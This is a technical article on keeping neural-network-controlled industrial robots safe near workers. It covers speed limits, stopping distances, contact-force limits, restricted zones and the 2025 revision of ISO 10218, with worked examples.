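# Speed limits and restricted zones for neural-network robots in industrial plants

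## Learned controllers and the workers near them

Industrial robots are reprogrammable machines, usually jointed arms, that move parts and tools in factories and warehouses. For most of their history, engineers have programmed their exact movements. Increasingly, a neural network turns camera images into motion commands, and nobody can predict those commands by inspecting the network's millions or billions of numerical weights. Engineers call such a network a learned controller, or policy. A moving arm can strike or crush a person, so a plant that uses a learned controller must limit how fast the robot moves, where it goes and how close it comes to people. Much of the safety engineering consists of defining those limits exactly and verifying that the robot stays within them.

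### From a taught path to a learned one

In a conventional installation, a technician steers the arm through a series of positions with a handheld control, stores them, and writes a program that connects them. The robot then repeats that path to within a fraction of a millimetre. If someone leaves a box in the way, the arm hits it, because the program doesn't check for obstacles. The traditional remedy is a fence with a gate and a switch that stops the robot when anyone opens the gate. Engineers can then easily work out the hazard in advance, because they know the path and know that nobody is standing in it.

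A learned controller takes away the first piece of knowledge, and taking down the fence removes the second. The most prominent current design is the vision-language-action model, a large learned controller that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motion. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, survey how these models work. At each moment the model receives one or more images, often along with the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, and the instruction. From these it computes a probability for each possible next action:

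π(action | images so far, joint readings so far, instruction)

An action may be a velocity for the gripper, a small change in its position or a torque for each joint. Inside the model, a visual encoder converts the images into vectors, a language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder produces numerical commands that the robot can execute.

Most of these models learn by imitation. Engineers collect demonstrations, often by operating a robot remotely, and adjust the model's weights until it assigns a high probability to the demonstrator's actions. One widely used collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. The training objective rewards only resemblance to the demonstrations, so it accounts for distance from people and contact force only to the extent that the demonstrators did. If no demonstrator encountered a situation, the model has no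 example of it to imitate.

Many models predict a chunk of future actions from a single observation. This makes the motion smoother, but the robot then moves for a while based on an old observation. If a chunk lasts half a second, a tool travelling at 1.5 m/s covers 0.75 m before the network takes account of a person who has just stepped in. Li and colleagues also point out that small errors compound over a long sequence of actions, and that a collision, unlike an offensive sentence, cannot be filtered out afterwards.

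### Packing car parts at Mercedes-Benz

These models have reached working production lines. On 10 November, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The company offers it for machines ranging from tabletop arms to full humanoids. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a proof-of-concept trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids, built by the American company Apptronik, picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers. One model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the robots succeeded 96% of the time. The logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 Apollo robots into warehouses over four years if trials go well, according to Robotics & Automation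 News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

The 96% figure measures how often the robot packs brackets correctly, not how safe it is to work near. A robot that swings its elbow past a technician's face still succeeds if it then sets the bracket down in the right place, while one that drops the bracket and freezes without hurting anyone fails. Injury depends on how often people are within reach, how fast the arm is moving when they are, and which part of the body it would hit, none of which the figure includes. The figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of packing because, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, Google DeepMind gave no number of trials, task duration or line pace.

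The company did release a safety benchmark alongside the trial, made up of unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. It reported that another of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of such manipulation. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) notes that the company presented the benchmark as a test of resistance to manipulation, not as a broad measure of robot safety. A robot that refuses every malicious instruction can still move too fast and too close to a worker's hand while carrying out a harmless one.

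### A simple cell, and what counts as a constraint

The limits are easier to reason about with a much simpler robot. Suppose a fixed arm, run by a learned controller, takes brackets from a bin and lays them in a tray. There is no fence, and a worker occasionally walks up to change the bin. The numbers below keep the arithmetic simple and don't describe a real product.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
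| Top speed of the tool centre point | 1.5 m/s |
| Reaction time | 0.1 s |
| Guaranteed braking | 5 m/s² |
| Worker's highest approach speed | 1.6 m/s |

The tool centre point is the reference point on the tool whose position and speed engineers usually measure. Reaction time is the time from the event that requires a stop to the start of braking, including sensing, computing and switching. A guaranteed deceleration is the minimum the arm achieves in its worst posture with its heaviest load.

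At top speed the tool travels 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m before braking begins. Braking then takes 1.5 / 5 = 0.3 s and covers 1.5² / (2 × 5) = 0.225 m, so the robot stops in 0.375 m and 0.4 s. In that time the worker can walk 0.64 m, which is further than the robot moves. Any rule about how close the two may come must allow for both movements, as the separation formula in robot safety standards does.

A constraint is a condition on the robot, its surroundings and time. Formally, it requires g(x, w, t) ≤ 0 at every time t, where x is the state of the robot (its joint positions and speeds), w is the state of the surroundings (where people are, whether a gate is open), and g is a function that engineers can evaluate. "The tool centre point never exceeds 1.5 m/s" depends only on the robot. "The tool stays out of the space above the tray while the worker's hands are there" also depends on the surroundings,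 and "the arm stands still within 0.4 s of a person crossing the light curtain" depends on time as well. "The robot moves carefully around people" is not a constraint, because no measurement could show whether the robot met it.

Speed limits and restricted zones apply to the arm's actual motion. The network only issues commands, and an arm with a heavy load may overshoot them. To guarantee that the motion stays within the limits, engineers therefore need to show how closely the arm follows the commands, as well as that the commands themselves are safe.

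### Testing, verification and enforcement

The most familiar way to check a constraint is to run the robot, or a simulation of it, and watch for violations. Testing often finds faults quickly, but it covers only the situations that somebody tried. If a robot completes n independent trials without a violation, its violation rate is below roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. To bring that bound down to one violation per million cycles, the example cell would need three million cycles without a violation, which would take 347 days of continuous operation at one cycle every ten seconds. The bound holds only for conditions like those of the trials, and it no longer applies once someone retrains the network.

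Verification is proof that a stated property holds for every input or state in a stated range. For instance, an engineer might prove that the network never commands a tool speed above 1.5 m/s for any joint positions and speeds within given bounds. This covers infinitely many cases, including ones that tests would miss. However, the proof applies only to the arm as modelled. If the mathematical model brakes harder than the real arm does, the proof does not establish the property for the real arm. Properties are harder to state when the network's input is a camera image, because it is very unclear how to define a condition such as "no person within one metre" in terms of pixels.

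A safety filter, or shield, can enforce the limits at run time without any proof about the network. It sits between the network and the motors, checks each command, and replaces unsafe ones. The guarantee then depends on the filter, which can be far simpler than the network. The filter needs trustworthy information about where the robot and the people are, and it must work fast and step in while a safe command still exists. If the tool is 0.3 m from a forbidden region and heading straight for it at full speed, the filter is too late, because the arm needs 0.375 m to stop.

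The methods work together in practice. Tests show whether the robot can do its job at all, and a filter is well suited to proof because it is small.

### Safety functions and ways of stopping

Filters and monitors run on hardware that can fail, so machine-safety engineering singles out safety functions, which are those whose failure would raise the risk of injury. One example is a monitored speed limit, which stops the robot if its measured speed exceeds the limit. The network controlling the bracket-packing robot need not be a safety function, provided something else guarantees the limits. It is harder to determine whether a network may ever serve as a safety function itself.

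The standard ISO 13849-1 defines five performance levels, a to e, for how reliably a safety function must work. Each level caps the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that would keep the function from acting when someone needed it.

| Performance level | Probability of dangerous failure per hour, below |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 |
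| d | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 |

Level d means less than one dangerous failure in 114 years of continuous running. By comparison, a robot that attempts one task a minute and succeeds at 96% of them fails 2.4 times an hour, a rate more than two million times higher. The comparison is loose because those failures are mostly dropped brackets. Designers reach the higher levels with duplicated channels, automatic self-tests and components of known failure rate. The level covers only the reliability of the safety function, so a level-e monitor set to 3 m/s will reliably allow the robot to move at 3 m/s even where that speed is unsafe.

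Most safety functions end in a stop, and the machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories. In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts power to the motors at once and mechanical brakes halt the arm. This relies on very little equipment, but each joint brakes on its own, so the arm may leave its path before it stops. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm under control and the power goes off once it has stopped. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on, which allows a quick restart but requires another safety function to ensure the arm stays still. The 5 m/s² in the example has to hold for whichever category the cell uses.

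### ISO 10218:2025

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025 for the first time since 2011. Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO, 2025), treats the robot as partly completed machinery and mainly concerns manufacturers. Part 2 covers the robot once someone has built it into a working installation, and mainly concerns integrators, the firms that do the building. *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), by Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots, who led the working group behind the revision, explains the vocabulary. A robot application comprises the tool on the arm, the workpieces, the task program and the intended use. It becomes a robot cell once it has safeguards that protect people, which can be laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions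 instead of a fence. A plant that assembles its own cell has to meet Part 2, just as an integrator does.

A learned controller replaces the task program. Under these definitions, it is part of the application, so a plant that retrains the network changes something the integrator assessed.

The 2025 edition of Part 1 is much more explicit than the 2011 edition. According to Nelson Shea, the old edition required just a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20, so every manufacturer has gaps to fill before the old edition lapses, probably in spring 2027. Part 1 covers, among other things, monitored speed limits, monitored standstill, and limits on stopping time and stopping distance. It sets separate requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops, and an annex explains how to measure a robot's stopping time and distance. Such measurements would supply a real value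 for the braking figure in the example. Part 1 also has a chapter on "verification and validation", but safety engineers use "verification" more loosely than neural-network researchers do, and include inspection, measurement and practical tests in it.

The revision also moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with people, into Part 2. Manufacturers had come to sell "collaborative robots" as though the robots were inherently safe around people. ISO has dropped the term on the ground that only an application can be collaborative. For example, a slow, light arm with rounded edges is no longer safe to work beside if someone fits it with a knife.

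No chapter heading in Part 1 of ISO 10218 mentions neural networks or machine learning. A speed limit applies to the arm whether a technician or a network chose the motion, so it suits a controller that nobody can inspect. The standard is less suited to the humanoids at Mercedes-Benz. In a reader's comment under The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), Akshay Chalana interprets the new definition of an industrial robot as including humanoids, but only for what their arms do. The standard does not cover the hazards of a machine that walks and can fall over.

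## Speed limits: which part, how fast and when

"The robot stays below 1.5 m/s" sounds like a complete rule, but nobody could check it as it stands, because a jointed arm has no single speed. The base stands still while the gripper moves, and every part in between has a speed of its own. A usable limit lists the parts it covers, the frame of reference for measuring their speed, and the condition under which it applies:

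speed of part p relative to frame R ≤ v_max, for every p on the list, whenever condition C holds

### Parts, frames and conditions

The tool centre point, the obvious place to measure speed, can be one of the slowest parts of the robot. Suppose the bracket-packing robot's upper arm and forearm are each 0.5 m long, and the arm folds until the tool is 0.1 m from the shoulder's axis. If only the shoulder turns, at 2 radians (about 115 degrees) per second, each point's speed in metres per second is twice its distance from the axis in metres, so the tool moves at 0.2 m/s and the elbow at 1.0 m/s. A carried load can also move faster than the tool centre point. If the wrist turns at the same rate about an axis through that point, the point stays still while the end of a bracket 0.4 m away moves at 0.8 m/s. On a taught path, a technician would see the elbow swing out and could correct it, but a learned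 controller may produce a different posture on every cycle.

Manufacturers therefore monitor several speeds at once. Epson's *Robot Controller Safety Function Manual* lists ten for a six-axis arm: the rotation speed of each joint, and the speed through space of the tool centre point and of joints 2, 3 and 5. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* lists separate limits for the tool, the elbow and the joints, and one for the whole robot's momentum. Joint limits matter most near a singularity, a posture in which even a slow tool movement can require a joint to rotate very fast. Universal Robots gives this as a reason for joint limits in the safety function tables of its e-Series manual (*Tabellen zu Sicherheitsfunktionen*).

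A monitor calculates a tool's speed from the tool dimensions entered in its settings. Epson warns that the dimensions in its safety settings are not linked to those in its programming software. If a technician fits a gripper that is 0.2 m longer and updates the dimensions only in the programming software, the monitor still calculates the speed of a point 0.2 m short of the real tip.

The frame of reference matters when the arm is mounted on a vehicle or a rail. If the base moves toward a person standing still at 1.0 m/s and the tool reaches forward at 0.8 m/s relative to the base, the tool approaches the person at 1.8 m/s. A limit based only on the joint sensors would account for just 0.8 m/s of that. According to Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires manufacturers to explain how the robot's speed limit can cover motion of the whole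 base. The company's interviewee expects this to be possible but "not an easy thing".

The condition for applying a speed limit is often an electrical signal. On Epson's controllers, a safety input can switch between three sets of maximum speeds, so a laser scanner could select a slower set when somebody walks up to change a bin. A limit can also vary continuously with the distance to a boundary or a person.

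### Stopping distance

One reason to limit speed is that a slower robot stops sooner. Let v be the speed when something happens that requires a stop, T the reaction time and a the guaranteed deceleration. During the reaction time the arm carries on at v and covers v·T. Braking then takes v/a seconds, at an average speed of v/2, and covers v²/(2a). The stopping distance is therefore

d = v·T + v²/(2a)

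With the example cell's values, T = 0.1 s and a = 5 m/s², the formula gives:

| Speed | Travel before braking | Travel while braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.025 m | 0.006 m | 0.031 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.05 m | 0.025 m | 0.075 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.225 m | 0.375 m |
| 3.0 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.9 m | 1.2 m |

Below 1.0 m/s the reaction time accounts for most of the distance, so a faster sensor helps more than a stronger brake. Above it, braking dominates and the distance grows with the square of the speed. Engineers can also solve the equation for v, to find the highest speed at which the robot can stop within a given distance:

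v = √(a²T² + 2ad) − aT

If only 0.2 m is free, the example arm may travel at 1.0 m/s.

The stopping distance depends heavily on the reaction time and deceleration. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use the same braking model for a UR10e, a common industrial arm, but with a reaction time of 0.15 s and a deceleration of 2.5 m/s². At 1.5 m/s, these values give 0.675 m, nearly twice the distance in the example.

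Some robots let the integrator limit the stopping time directly. Universal Robots' *Robot Limits* explains that a setting of 300 ms limits the robot to speeds from which it can stop within that time. In the example, allowing 200 ms for braking would cap the tool's speed at 1.0 m/s.

### 250 mm/s in manual operation

The best-known speed limit in robotics is 250 mm/s, and it applies when a technician is standing next to the arm, for instance to teach it positions or watch a retrained network make its first moves. The fence is open and the technician may be within reach, so the robot has to move slowly enough for them to get away. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Function Manual for Collaborative Robot* gives that reason and applies the limit both in manual mode and when someone guides the arm by hand. The example arm would stop from that speed in 31 mm.

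The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 keeps the 250 mm/s limit. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by the standards-committee member Matthias Umbreit, reproduces the Part 2 entry for "reduced speed". This mandatory safety function limits speed to a value set for the application, "which shall be no greater than 250 mm/s", with performance level d as the default. The integrator may therefore have to set a lower value. In *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, a thread on the Universal Robots forum, a user quotes clause 5.5.6.1 as covering the "speed of accessible moving parts", which includes an elbow or a long workpiece if somebody can reach it. Epson's teaching mode already limits joints 2, 3 and 5, as well as the tool, to 250 mm/s.

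ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that the standard also has requirements for a manual high-speed mode. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), which describes the draft, explains that in the reduced-speed mode a robot must monitor its speed with a safety function unless it belongs to Class I, the class for very weak robots.

The forum user asked whether the clause also bans faster movement in an unfenced cell running automatically. One reply held that the clause only defines "reduced speed", and that a risk assessment may justify a higher speed. Another described a palletising robot with a padded gripper running at 650 mm/s without guards, after a safety engineer had measured its collision forces. The first reply's reading fits the rest of Part 2, which limits force and pressure in cells where contact may happen, though forum replies have no legal authority.

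### Contact force

Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch a person, provided the force and pressure stay below limits for the body part. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, set out the formula that the 2016 specification uses to convert a force limit into a speed. It treats the body part as a spring attached to a mass. When robot and body part meet at relative speed v, the spring has to absorb an energy of ½μv², and a spring of stiffness k that has absorbed this much pushes back with a force F for which F²/(2k) = ½μv². Solving for v gives

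v = F / √(μk), with μ = 1 / (1/m_body + 1/m_robot)

- v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the body part, in m/s.
- F is the highest permitted force on that body part, in newtons.
- k is the stiffness of the body part, in newtons per metre.
- m_body is the mass of the body part that takes part in the collision.
- m_robot is half the mass of the robot's moving links plus the whole load.
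- μ is the effective mass of the two together, which is always below the smaller of them.

Suppose the bracket-packing arm has 18 kg of moving links and carries 1 kg, so m_robot is 10 kg. Kirschner and colleagues quote the hand and back values from an annex of ISO/TS 15066, and the chest values come from the same annex.

| Body part | m_body | k | F | μ | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
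| Hand | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Back | 40 kg | 35 N/mm | 420 N | 8 kg | 0.79 m/s |
| Chest | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 280 N | 8 kg | 0.63 m/s |

The hand and chest have the same force limit, but the speed limit for the chest is less than half that for the hand. A free hand is light and gets knocked aside, while the chest hardly moves and has to absorb about 14 times as much energy at the same speed. The chest is softer than the hand, but that offsets only part of the difference. If m_robot is below about 1.3 kg, the hand requires the lower speed, because its greater stiffness matters more than its low mass.

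On these figures, the example arm's speed of 1.5 m/s is too fast for any of the three. Even 0.63 m/s would be slow enough only if the worker were standing still, because v is a relative speed and a person walking into the arm adds their own speed to it.

The force limits come from studies of when people begin to feel pain, and Kirschner and colleagues point out that pain is a poor measure of how severe an injury would be. In the specification itself, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), ISO says it expects the values to change over time.

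### Sharp edges, trapped hands and heads

The formula includes force but not contact area. A force of 100 N on a padded surface of 10 cm² produces a pressure of 10 N/cm², while the same force on a metal edge of 1 mm² produces 10,000 N/cm². ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact and, as Kirschner and colleagues report, calls for avoiding sharp contact in every case. The example robot carries metal brackets, so keeping to 0.63 m/s would not establish whether a collision with a bracket's edge is safe. The plant would have to cover the edge, hold the bracket so that it can't strike anyone, or prevent contact altogether.

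The calculation also assumes that the hand is free to move. The specification distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot can clamp it against something. If the arm presses the worker's hand into the tray, the hand can't recoil, so 0.6 kg is no longer the right value for m_body. One common correction treats m_body as infinite, which makes μ equal to m_robot. The permitted speed in the example then falls from 1.36 to 0.32 m/s.

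Kirschner and colleagues tested that correction with four commercial arms and a force-measuring device. They ran each arm into the device at the speed that should have produced 280 N, at one position near the centre of the workspace and one further out. A Techman TM5 produced 427 N at the central position and 292 N at the outer one, both at 0.28 m/s. A more detailed model of the robot's mass did no better. With that model, a Franka Emika arm, the only one with the necessary data, reached 413 N. The team did not try the speeds calculated for a free hand, around 1.25 m/s, because they expected forces above the device's 500 N limit. But for the back, the formula mostly predicted too much force and would have slowed the robot unnecessarily. *Learning body models* (2021), a habilitation thesis from the Czech Technical University in Prague, also found large errors in both directions.

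These results are a good reason to treat the formula as a first estimate and measure the forces on the real arm. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to measure one position and one body part, and estimate 5.2 hours for three positions and two body parts. The measurements have to be repeated whenever the cell changes. With a taught path, engineers can pick the few places where the arm could trap someone. But a learned controller may reach the tray in many postures, and the measured force depends on posture, so three positions would cover much less of what the robot might do.

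ISO/TS 15066 sets no permitted force for a free impact on the skull, forehead or face, so the formula has no value of F for the head. The integrator therefore has to keep the moving robot away from heads. The Prague thesis reports that the robot performed best when it ran at full speed until a person came within a set distance, then slowed to a speed safe for contact, and stopped only when the person's head came near.

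### Adapting speed to the nearest body part

A robot arm that always moves slowly enough to be safe for the most delicate body part wastes a lot of time when only a thigh, or nobody, is near. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, tested whether neural networks could recover some of that time. In their setup, the networks locate the worker and a conventional program moves the robot.

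A camera records the workspace in colour and depth. A network finds the person in the colour image, and the depth data give the distance from each detected point to a box drawn around the robot. If a body part comes closer than a set separation distance, a safety controller lowers the arm's maximum speed to the limit for that part. The framework is meant to ensure that the arm is slow enough when a collision happens, not to prevent every collision.

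Bricher and Müller found the speeds by experiment. They drove a KUKA LBR iiwa, a seven-joint arm, into a force-measuring device ten times at each of five speeds and compared the measurements with the stricter limits for clamped contact.

| Body part | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 50 mm/s |
| Hands, fingers and lower arms | 100 mm/s |
| Upper arms | 100 mm/s |
| Chest | 100 mm/s |
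| Thighs | 200 mm/s |
| Lower legs | 50 mm/s |

The 100 mm/s limit for a hand is less than a tenth of the 1.36 m/s that the formula gives for the example arm and a free hand. The robots and tools differ, but much of the gap arises because the lower limit is set for a hand that may be trapped.

In the trial, the robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs on the same block. The researchers compared four kinds of network with two alternatives. One was a laser scanner that cut the robot's speed to 50 mm/s whenever anyone came close. The other used no sensor and kept the robot at 50 mm/s throughout.

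| Method | Longest delay | Mean cycle time |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 370 ms | 24.84 s |
| Outline of the body | 559 ms | 25.60 s |
| Positions of the joints | 305 ms | 22.81 s |
| Outline of each body part | 812 ms | 22.78 s |
| Laser scanner | not reported | 26.98 s |
| No sensor | none | 35.08 s |

The best network shortened the cycle by about 16% compared with the scanner and 35% compared with no sensor. It was also the slowest of the four to respond, taking 812 ms. A worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.3 m in that time, so the robot had to slow down much earlier, but locating body parts more accurately made up for this. The two methods that cannot distinguish a thigh from a head shortened the cycle by only 5 to 8% compared with the scanner, which suggests that at least half of the best network's gain over the scanner came from distinguishing body parts.

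The speed gain is more convincing than the safety case. The separation distance allows for the worker's movement during the delay, but it allows only 5 mm for the robot's movement and nothing for braking. At its full speed of 1.6 m/s, the robot could travel up to 0.49 m during even the shortest of the four delays. The best network also failed to locate the left lower arm in 41% of measurements when a person sat 5.5 m from the camera with arms stretched out. Bricher and Müller tested the system with one person and one task, and they call the work a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

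### Commanded and actual speed

These limits protect people only if the arm stays within them. Software can cap the neural network's speed commands, for example by reducing a 2 m/s command to 1.5 m/s before passing it on, but the arm's actual speed also depends on its motor controller and load. ABB's robots report programmed and actual tool speed as two separate signals, according to a reply in *How to obtain the current speed of the robot?* on the company's user forum.

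Actual speed can differ from commanded speed in several ways. A motor controller with a damping ratio of 0.5, a measure of how quickly oscillations die out, overshoots a sudden change in commanded speed by 16%, so a command to go from rest to 1.5 m/s produces a peak of 1.74 m/s. If the network commands positions, clipping limits the distance between one target and the next, say to 30 mm every 20 ms, or 1.5 m/s. An arm that snags for three steps falls 90 mm behind and may exceed that speed as it catches up. If the network commands torques, there is no commanded speed to clip. Clipping the tool's speed also doesn't limit the elbow's speed. In *Limit Maximum Speed*, another thread on the ABB forum, a user had found a setting that seemed to cap the tool's speed but worried that the wrist or elbow could still trip the safety monitor.

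A monitored speed limit applies to the robot's measured speed, which a safety-rated circuit in the drive or robot controller calculates from the joint angles. It trips whether the neural network, the motor controller or a heavy load caused the excess speed. Epson's version then cuts the motor torque at once.

Even so, the monitor reacts only after the arm has crossed the limit. Doosan Robotics' *Robot Limits* cautions that a safety limit is the condition that triggers the stop, and that the robot's position and the force on it may differ from the limit once the robot has stopped. Suppose the example arm can accelerate at 4 m/s² and a fault drives it at full power. If the monitor trips at 1.5 m/s and needs the full reaction time of 0.1 s, the tool reaches 1.9 m/s before it begins to slow. It travels 0.53 m in total, instead of the 0.375 m given by the stopping-distance formula, which assumes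 a constant speed during the reaction time.

To keep the tool below 1.5 m/s even then, the integrator has to set the monitor to 1.1 m/s. The clip on the network's commands must be lower still, or ordinary overshoot would keep stopping the robot. If the arm is clipped to a normal working speed of 0.9 m/s, a 16% overshoot reaches 1.04 m/s, which does not trigger the monitor.

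## Restricted zones: what must stay out of where

An arm that never exceeds 0.9 m/s can still swing into the space where a worker is bending over the bin, so plants also restrict where the robot may go. The rule "Keep the robot away from the tray" is as incomplete as "stay below 1.5 m/s", because it doesn't specify where the tray's space ends, which parts of the robot must stay out of it, or when.

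### Region, parts and condition

A restricted zone consists of a region of space Z, a list of robot parts and a condition C:

p(q) ∩ Z = ∅ for every part p on the list, whenever C holds

Here q stands for the arm's joint angles and p(q) for the space that part p fills at those angles. The rule means that no listed part may overlap the region Z. Engineers can simplify the check by representing a part as a sphere of radius r, whose centre must then stay at least r away from Z. Manufacturers simplify the region too. Doosan Robotics' *Safety Zone Overview (Valid from GF020500)* lists a sphere, a cylinder, an upright or tilted box, and a shape enclosed by several planes as options.

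A keep-out zone is a region the robot must not enter, and a keep-in zone is one it must not leave. ABB offered both kinds in a 2010 data sheet for its SafeMove safety system. A keep-in zone amounts to a keep-out zone covering everything outside it, so when several keep-in zones are active, the robot must stay where they all overlap. In *SafeMove Safe Tool Zone (STZ)*, a thread on ABB's user forum, a user had set up two adjoining keep-in zones and a keep-out zone, all permanently active, and wanted the robot to move through both keep-in zones. A reply explained that the robot would have to be inside both at once. Adjoining boxes share at most a face, so the robot would have almost no room to move. One larger keep-in zone would solve the problem. Keep-out zones don't cause it, because a robot can be outside several regions at once.

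A zone may always be active, like one around a pillar, or it may depend on a door switch or laser scanner. In the example cell, the space above the tray could be off limits only while the worker interrupts a light curtain. A zone can also move with a person, which requires continuously measuring that person's position.

Sometimes the manufacturer sets part of the condition for when a zone is active. On robots from the American company Brooks Automation, certified zones are active only during program-controlled motion, because the robot can reach higher speeds only then. A plant that streams commands from a neural network to such a robot would need to find out whether those commands count as program-controlled.

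### The same zone in joint angles

Engineers define restricted zones in the workspace, in metres, but a robot's motors control the angles of its joints. Each zone therefore has an image in the space of joint angles, which is the set of all postures that put a listed part inside the zone. This image can have a very different shape from the zone itself.

Take the example arm seen from above, with its upper arm and forearm each 0.5 m long, and suppose the tool must not go more than 0.8 m forward of the shoulder. If q₁ is the shoulder angle and q₂ the elbow angle, both zero when the arm points straight ahead, the forbidden postures are those with

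0.5 cos q₁ + 0.5 cos(q₁ + q₂) > 0.8

On a graph of q₁ against q₂, the straight boundary becomes an oval around the outstretched posture. It crosses the q₁ axis at about ±37° and the q₂ axis at about ±53°.

A small zone can also correspond to two separate regions of joint angles. For example, the tool can reach a point 0.8 m straight ahead with the elbow 0.3 m to either the left or the right of the line from shoulder to tool. A proof or filter that works with joint angles has to exclude both postures.

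Limits on joint angles are simpler to check. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* includes an upper and a lower position limit for each joint. If the example arm's shoulder may only turn left of straight ahead, the elbow can never be on the right. But such limits produce curved boundaries in the workspace, which rarely match the shape of a tray or walkway.

### Elbow, forearm and load

If a worker stands 0.3 m to the right of the line from the robot's shoulder to its tool, one of the two postures puts the robot's elbow where the worker is standing, and the other keeps it 0.6 m away. The tool centre point is in the same place in both postures, so a monitor that checks only that point cannot distinguish them.

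Checking both ends of a link is enough if the permitted space is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A link with both ends inside such a space lies entirely inside it, ignoring the link's thickness. The permitted space is always convex if it is defined by planes and the robot must stay on one side of each. A box-shaped keep-out zone leaves a permitted space that isn't convex, so a 0.5 m forearm can pass through a box 0.2 m wide with the elbow on one side and the tool on the other. To detect this, the monitor also has to check points along the forearm.

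The load needs its own entry on the list. If the robot grips a bracket at one end and the other end is 0.4 m from the tool centre point, a sphere of radius 0.4 m around that point covers the bracket in every orientation, but it also blocks a lot of harmless space. A second, smaller sphere at the far end would fit much more tightly, but this works only if the robot always grips brackets the same way. A learned controller may grip one by the middle or the wrong end, so the large sphere is safer unless a sensor confirms the grip.

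### The speed limit near an edge

A moving arm can't stop instantly at a boundary, so every zone implies a speed limit in the space next to it. Using the stopping distance derived earlier, an arm at distance d from the edge must satisfy

v·T + v²/(2a) ≤ d

With the example's reaction time of 0.1 s and braking of 5 m/s², the highest permitted speeds are:

| Distance to the edge | Highest speed |
|---|---|
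| 0.02 m | 0.17 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0.37 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.62 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.375 m | 1.50 m/s |

Using the tool's full speed, rather than only the component towards the zone, allows for changes of direction before the tool stops. A tool sliding along the edge is less dangerous than one heading straight for it, and the component alone is enough if the arm brakes along a predictable path. In a category 0 stop, however, the arm may not follow such a path, and a neural network can also turn the tool towards the zone during the reaction time.

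If a fault accelerates the arm at 4 m/s² throughout the reaction time, the permitted speed at 0.10 m falls from 0.62 to 0.30 m/s.

Many controllers can't vary the limit continuously, so they change it in steps. ABB's *CRB 15000 Product Manual* (2022) tells integrators to reduce the speed in the neighbouring zone so that the arm stops in time even if it enters at the highest speed allowed there. For the example arm, a 0.20 m band around the forbidden region would need a limit of 1.0 m/s, and the arm would have to slow to that speed by the time it reached the band.

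### Universal Robots' safety planes

Universal Robots' arms restrict position with safety planes. Each plane divides space in two, and the monitored points must stay on the permitted side. These points are the elbow, the tool flange (where the tool bolts on) and up to two points that the integrator defines. Universal Robots' *Tool Position Restriction* explains that, for each point they define, the integrator enters its offset from the flange and the radius of a sphere around it. The limits on tool speed, force and stopping distance also use this offset, so one wrong entry can affect four safety functions.

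Universal Robots' *Safety Planes* warns that the planes limit only the tool spheres and the elbow, and that other parts of the arm may cross them. The elbow restriction is on by default, but integrators can switch it off, and they can exempt the flange when the tool is long. A plane can apply in normal operation, in a reduced mode with stricter limits, or in both. It can also trigger reduced mode when the tool or elbow crosses it.

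The safety table lists tolerances for the planes of 40 mm in position and 3° in tool orientation. On a cautious reading, a monitored point could be 40 mm past the plane. A 3° error would move the far end of the 0.4 m bracket another 21 mm.

As a monitored point approaches an active plane, the robot may reduce its speed or torque to keep the point on the permitted side. If the point crosses the plane anyway, or the safety system detects a fault, the robot stops and cuts the power to its motors.

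An input signal can also switch a plane on. The robot has two inputs for this, and the plane is active when both are low, so a cable break that cuts both signals activates the restriction. But the company states that if the signal arrives when the tool is too close to stop, the tool will pass the plane. At 1.5 m/s, the example arm could end up 0.375 m beyond it, or stop deep inside the zone if it was already there. The light curtain therefore has to be far enough from the tray that the arm stops before a hand arrives. An external signal can take even longer to switch the robot to reduced mode, up to 500 ms, during which the example arm could travel 0.75 m.

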